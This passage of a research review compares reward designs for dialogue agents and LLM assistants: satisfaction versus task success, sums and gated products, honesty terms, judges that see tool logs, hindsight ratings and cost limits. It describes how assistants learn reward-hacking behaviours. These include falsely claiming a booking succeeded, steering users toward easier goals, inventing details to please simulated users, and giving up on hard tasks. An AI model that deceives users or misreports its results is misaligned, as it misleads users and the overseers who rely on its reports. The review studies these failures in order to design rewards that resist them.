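The network estimates whether the system provided what the caller asked for *during the call*. This fixes the problem of callers who stray, but because the goal is taken from the conversation, a system can earn a reward by steering the caller's goal. A system with 20 possible actions has little room to do this, but an assistant that writes its own sentences has far more.

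### Satisfaction in place of success

*On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker, 2017) replaced task success with interaction quality, the expert-based satisfaction score that Ultes later used in his tests with restaurants and laptops. The system handled simulated calls to a bus information line and earned 20 points if the estimated interaction quality at the end of the call was at least 4 out of 5. Comparison systems earned the 20 points for giving the right bus. Both rewards subtracted a point per turn.

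After 1,000 training calls, the systems trained on quality succeeded 56.3% of the time (±11.8) and those trained on success 45.4% (±9.5), averaged over five training runs. Ultes and colleagues say this difference isn't statistically significant. They consider it clear that the quality reward led to higher satisfaction, but estimated satisfaction was 2.0 out of 5 with the quality reward and 1.5 with the success reward, each ±0.5, so that difference is also uncertain.

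*Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) later compared the two rewards on the same bus line, estimating quality from the words of the conversation instead of signals from the speech recognizer. When callers had four details to specify, both rewards led to 99% success. With six details, the quality reward led to 97% and the success reward to 81%. A graded quality score can credit a failed call for going partly right, which may have helped the system learn from only 1,000 calls.

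The same quality estimator worked very poorly in a new domain. When Rojas-Barahona used it to train a restaurant system, the system's success rate was 44%, compared with 99% when trained with the success reward. The estimator had learned to recognize good conversations about buses. A success check avoids this problem because the developer supplies the new domain's goals along with its database.

### Training on both

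Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, gave a restaurant system both rewards. Let s be 1 for success and 0 for failure, u the estimated quality rescaled to run from 0 to 1, T the number of turns, and w the weight on success. They tried a sum,

20(ws + (1 − w)u) − T,

and a "gated" version in which a failed conversation earns nothing for being pleasant:

20s(w + (1 − w)u) − T.

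The conditions were fairly hard, since the simulated users volunteered little information and the system misunderstood 15% of what they said. Five systems learned with each formula, each from 3,000 conversations. The table gives average results for some of the weights, with quality on the original scale of 1 to 5.

| Weight on success | Success, sum | Success, gated | Quality, sum | Quality, gated |
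|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 80% | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 85% | 2.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 88% | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 90% | 87% | 1.96 | 2.31 |

When the two rewards were combined in a weighted sum, putting all the weight on satisfaction lowered task success by 12 points. At a weight of 0.6, which Ultes and Maier recommend, success was only 2 points below the maximum, and quality was 0.38 higher than with success alone. However, the program that estimated quality for the table also supplied the reward, and no people took part.

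The table isn't good evidence that the gated formula improves quality, although the gated systems score higher at every weight. Ultes and Maier suspect that removing failed conversations from the quality reward made it less noisy. But when w is 1, both formulas reduce to 20s − T, and the gated systems still score 0.35 higher, a larger gap than at 0.6. Each system learned all the weights at once, so what it learned at other weights may have carried over, or the difference may be chance.

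Ultes and Maier tested the systems in 252 prepared situations to see what they had learned. Systems trained with more weight on satisfaction confirmed more often ("You'd like Italian food?"), while those trained with more weight on success often asked for a new detail instead ("Which part of town?"). Systems at the two extremes still chose the same action in 69% of situations. In this study, the choice of reward mainly affected how often the system checked that it had understood.

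### The comparison with language models

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on two small language models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5 (4 billion). The models helped simulated users find and book places such as restaurants. After the same initial training, each model was trained further on success, on the user's sentiment, or on both. Sentiment was the emotion the simulated user expressed after each reply, scored +1, 0 or −1, rather than a rating of the whole episode. "Detail errors" are details that a reply left out or made up.

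| Further training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: detail errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 |

Llama's users were happiest when it was trained on sentiment alone, but its results were also the worst. Success fell by 5.7 points, and detail errors rose by almost half. Each version was tested on 3,000 conversations, so the drop in success is too big to be sampling noise. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model could please the simulated user even with invented or incomplete information. But the same reward didn't lower Phi's success, so the drop isn't inevitable.

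Both models had their highest success rates with the combined reward, but the margins over success alone were only 1.1 and 0.4 points, which could be chance. Phi's users were also slightly less happy under the combined reward than under success alone. Adding sentiment therefore didn't visibly harm success or clearly improve it. The experiment also didn't test the situation that matters most for the flight example, where a tool fails without the user seeing it and the user rates the whole conversation afterwards.

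### Adding the scores

In the flight example, rescaling the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 gives the following rewards, where λ is the weight on the rating.

| Episode | s | u | Sum: s + λu | Product: s(1 + λu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: books correctly | 1 | 0.75 | 1 + 0.75λ | 1 + 0.75λ |
| B: falsely claims to have booked | 0 | 1 | λ | 0 |
| C: admits that the booking failed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25λ | 0 |
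| D: books correctly after many questions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5λ | 1 + 0.5λ |

When the two rewards are summed, the false claim scores higher than the honest admission for any positive λ. It also scores higher than the slow but correct booking when λ is above 2, and it scores highest of all when λ is above 4.

Problems start at lower values of λ than these thresholds suggest, because GRPO reinforces any response that scores above the group's average. The average is 0.5 + 0.625λ, and the false claim exceeds it once λ is above about 1.33. Even at Ultes and Maier's recommended weight, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.67, the false claim is only 0.25 below average while the admission is 0.75 below, so training would discourage the admission three times as strongly as the false claim.

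Making λ very small is safe for the four episodes in the table, but not when the booking system is down and every attempt fails. Suppose the assistant lies in four attempts and admits the failure in the other four. Each lie earns λ and each admission earns 0.25λ. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ out, leaving advantages of +1 for lying and −1 for admitting the failure. A weight of 0.01 therefore teaches lying on these tasks as strongly as a weight of 10. Without that division, a small λ would weaken the incentive to lie, but lying would still have the higher advantage.

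The sum can also favor goal steering, even when success is checked against the original goal. In the earlier example, an assistant that suggests an easier alternative scores 0.20 on the original goal, while one that attempts the request scores 0.40. But the suggestion leads to a completed booking of some kind 65% of the time, compared with 40% for the attempt. If users give 0.75 to any completed booking and 0.25 to a failure, the average rating is 0.575 with the suggestion and 0.45 without it. Steering earns the higher total whenever λ is above 1.6.

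### Multiplying them

Multiplying the two rewards is equivalent to Ultes and Maier's gate, apart from the scale and the turn penalty. An assistant that lies about a failed booking earns nothing from the rating. The rating only affects the ranking of successful bookings, so the quick one (A) still beats the slow one (D). If success is checked against the user's original goal, the assistant also earns nothing for pleasing a user who has switched to another goal. If success is checked against the final goal, multiplying increases the reward for steering the user, because an appealing suggestion earns both the success and the rating.

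The drawback is that the product depends entirely on the check being correct. If a faulty test fails a correct program, the product is zero, however highly the user rated it. The product also can't be computed for the many requests that have no success check.

Both failures score zero under the product, so honesty needs a term of its own:

s(1 + λu) + μh,

where h is 1 if the assistant's account of the result is true and 0 otherwise. The false claim still earns 0, but the admission now earns μ. When every attempt fails, even a tiny μ is enough to favour the truth, for the same reason that a tiny λ was enough to favour the lie.

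A large μ can also teach the assistant to give up on difficult tasks. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 20% of difficult bookings and misreports half of its failures. Leaving out the rating, trying earns an average of 0.2 + 0.6μ, while giving up at once and saying so earns μ. Giving up therefore earns more when μ is above 0.5. Further training might eventually correct the misreporting, but the assistant could learn to stop trying before that happens.

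Some developers have rewarded specific behaviour instead of using ratings. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) adds scores for proactivity and personalization to a verifiable success reward. The personalization score includes a bonus of 0.05 for fully complying with the user's stated preferences and penalties for violating them. Because this score depends on how the user wants the agent to behave rather than on whether the user ended up pleased, the agent gains less from hiding bad news.

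### Giving the judge the tool record

Computing h requires comparing what the assistant said with what happened, and an LLM judge can do this only if it sees the tool calls. In GAUGE, the judge with access to the tool calls tracked success much better than the imitation shopper did. Evidence also helped the simulated users in PersonaCUABench, who accepted 56% of failed actions at first and 27% after seeing the website.

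Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, narrow the judge's task by breaking down what the agent should do on each turn into yes-or-no criteria, each tied to explicit evidence. The judge then classifies small facts instead of forming an overall impression. In the flight example, a criterion might be that the booking tool returned a confirmation before the assistant announced one. Falsely claiming that the flight was booked would fail this criterion, while admitting the failure would not, so the assistant is no longer rewarded for hiding a failure that the log records.

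Checking the log doesn't help with failures that it doesn't record, and some logs contain simulated results. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the tools so that they don't have to build an airline's database. The judge can then check that the agent was faithful to the simulated result, but no real booking was made.

The record helps against goal steering only if the assistant says something false, such as that a flight is full when the search found seats.

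### Rating after the result is known

A developer can also let the user find out what happened before asking for a rating, instead of showing the evidence to a judge. *RLHS* tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot can see the full specifications of three products, while a simulated customer has to ask about them. The customer buys something or leaves, and then rates the service. In the "hindsight" version, the customer learns whether the purchase meets their requirements before giving the rating.

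An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. A language model simulates the result instead, and its prompt can leave out the chatbot's sales talk. The simulated result may still be wrong, but without the sales talk in the prompt, the chatbot can't make the result more flattering by exaggerating.

The paper measures how well the customer did with a "true utility" score. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, up to a maximum of 1. When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training but true utility fell below zero. Both rose when it trained on hindsight ratings.

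The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products before deciding.

| Trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

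The immediate ratings are nearly the same, so a survey at the end of the chat would not have revealed a problem with the first chatbot, even though its customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. This is unusually good evidence that immediate ratings from real people can be misleading, although the ratings used for training came from a language model rather than from the people who tested the chatbots. The chatbots' answers were also written in advance, so participants couldn't question them about a doubtful claim.

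A rating given in hindsight, like the one from the airport in the original example, removes the fault that let the false booking claim earn such a high reward. It requires a result that somebody can discover or simulate reliably. In the shop, the simulation could use the products' actual specifications, but a developer who has those could write a success check instead. A hindsight rating is more useful when the facts are available but the user still has to weigh them, for instance against the price.

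Hindsight feedback does little about goal steering. The mathematical model in *RLHS* holds the customer's preferences fixed, and the participants were assigned their requirements, so nobody could come to want a different television. The feedback is also incomplete, because buyers found out whether their purchase was suitable, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. Hindsight feedback would therefore not correct a chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase, and its true utility score would be a neutral 0.

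### Using user signals only to rank

Meta rejected two of its predictors of user reactions as direct training targets but kept them for selecting good replies. Selection is gentler than reinforcement learning because it can only choose from replies the model already writes. Suppose 1% of a model's replies contain a lie and the predictor always scores those replies highest. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight replies would then produce a lie about 7.7% of the time, because the rest of the time none of the eight contains one.

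The limit applies to a single round of selection. If the developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate the chosen replies and then selects again, the share of lies could rise from 1% to 8%, then 47%, then 99%. Real training wouldn't copy the selected replies so perfectly, but Williams and colleagues' models learned to lie from similar repeated rounds.

It is safer to rank only the attempts that pass a success check. In the flight example, this leaves the two correct bookings, and the quick one ranks first because it has the higher rating. A lie about a failed booking then can't be rewarded, while ratings still influence how the assistant serves the user. Goal steering is affected in the same way as with the product of the two rewards. If the check accepts whatever the user finally asked for, an attempt that steers the user counts as a success, and the ranking favours the most agreeable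 way of steering.

### Putting a limit on cost

An agent can also win good ratings with the company's money. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* describes how the delivery company Meituan trained agents to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food, where the agent may offer a voucher. Its method, Cost-aware Multi-turn Policy Optimization (CMPO), scores each turn by

final satisfaction + turn score − ν × voucher,

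and then normalizes the scores much as GRPO does. A simulated customer supplies the satisfaction, an LLM judge gives the turn score for things like empathy and following the rules, and "voucher" is 1 if the agent offers compensation on that turn. The penalty ν adjusts itself during training. It rises when agents give out vouchers in more than 30% of conversations, and falls when they give out fewer.

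The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the harder set of customers.

| Training | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The penalty kept spending within a point of the limit. The paper says that without it, the agent maximizes satisfaction by handing out too much compensation. But satisfaction was slightly lower without the penalty, and an untrained GPT-4.1 gave vouchers in 70% of conversations yet scored only 1.91 on satisfaction. Vouchers alone don't seem to have been enough to satisfy these simulated customers.

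CMPO also tests whether training on satisfaction can improve verified success. The reward included no success check, yet a larger 14-billion-parameter model passed 28% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench after this training, compared with 20% after imitation alone, and gained about 4 points in retail and telecom. The airline gain is only four tasks out of 50, and the turn scores may account for much of the improvement. Still, a satisfaction reward combined with a judge of conduct doesn't have to lower task success.

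The voucher limit stops the agent from overspending to please customers, but it doesn't stop the agent from lying, since falsely promising a refund requires no voucher. It could also make goal steering worse. If a customer who wants compensation settles for a warm apology and still gives a good rating, the agent avoids a penalty, so it gains from getting customers to ask for less. The limit is also an average over all conversations, so an agent can stay within it while giving vouchers to the customers who complain hardest instead of those whose food never arrived.
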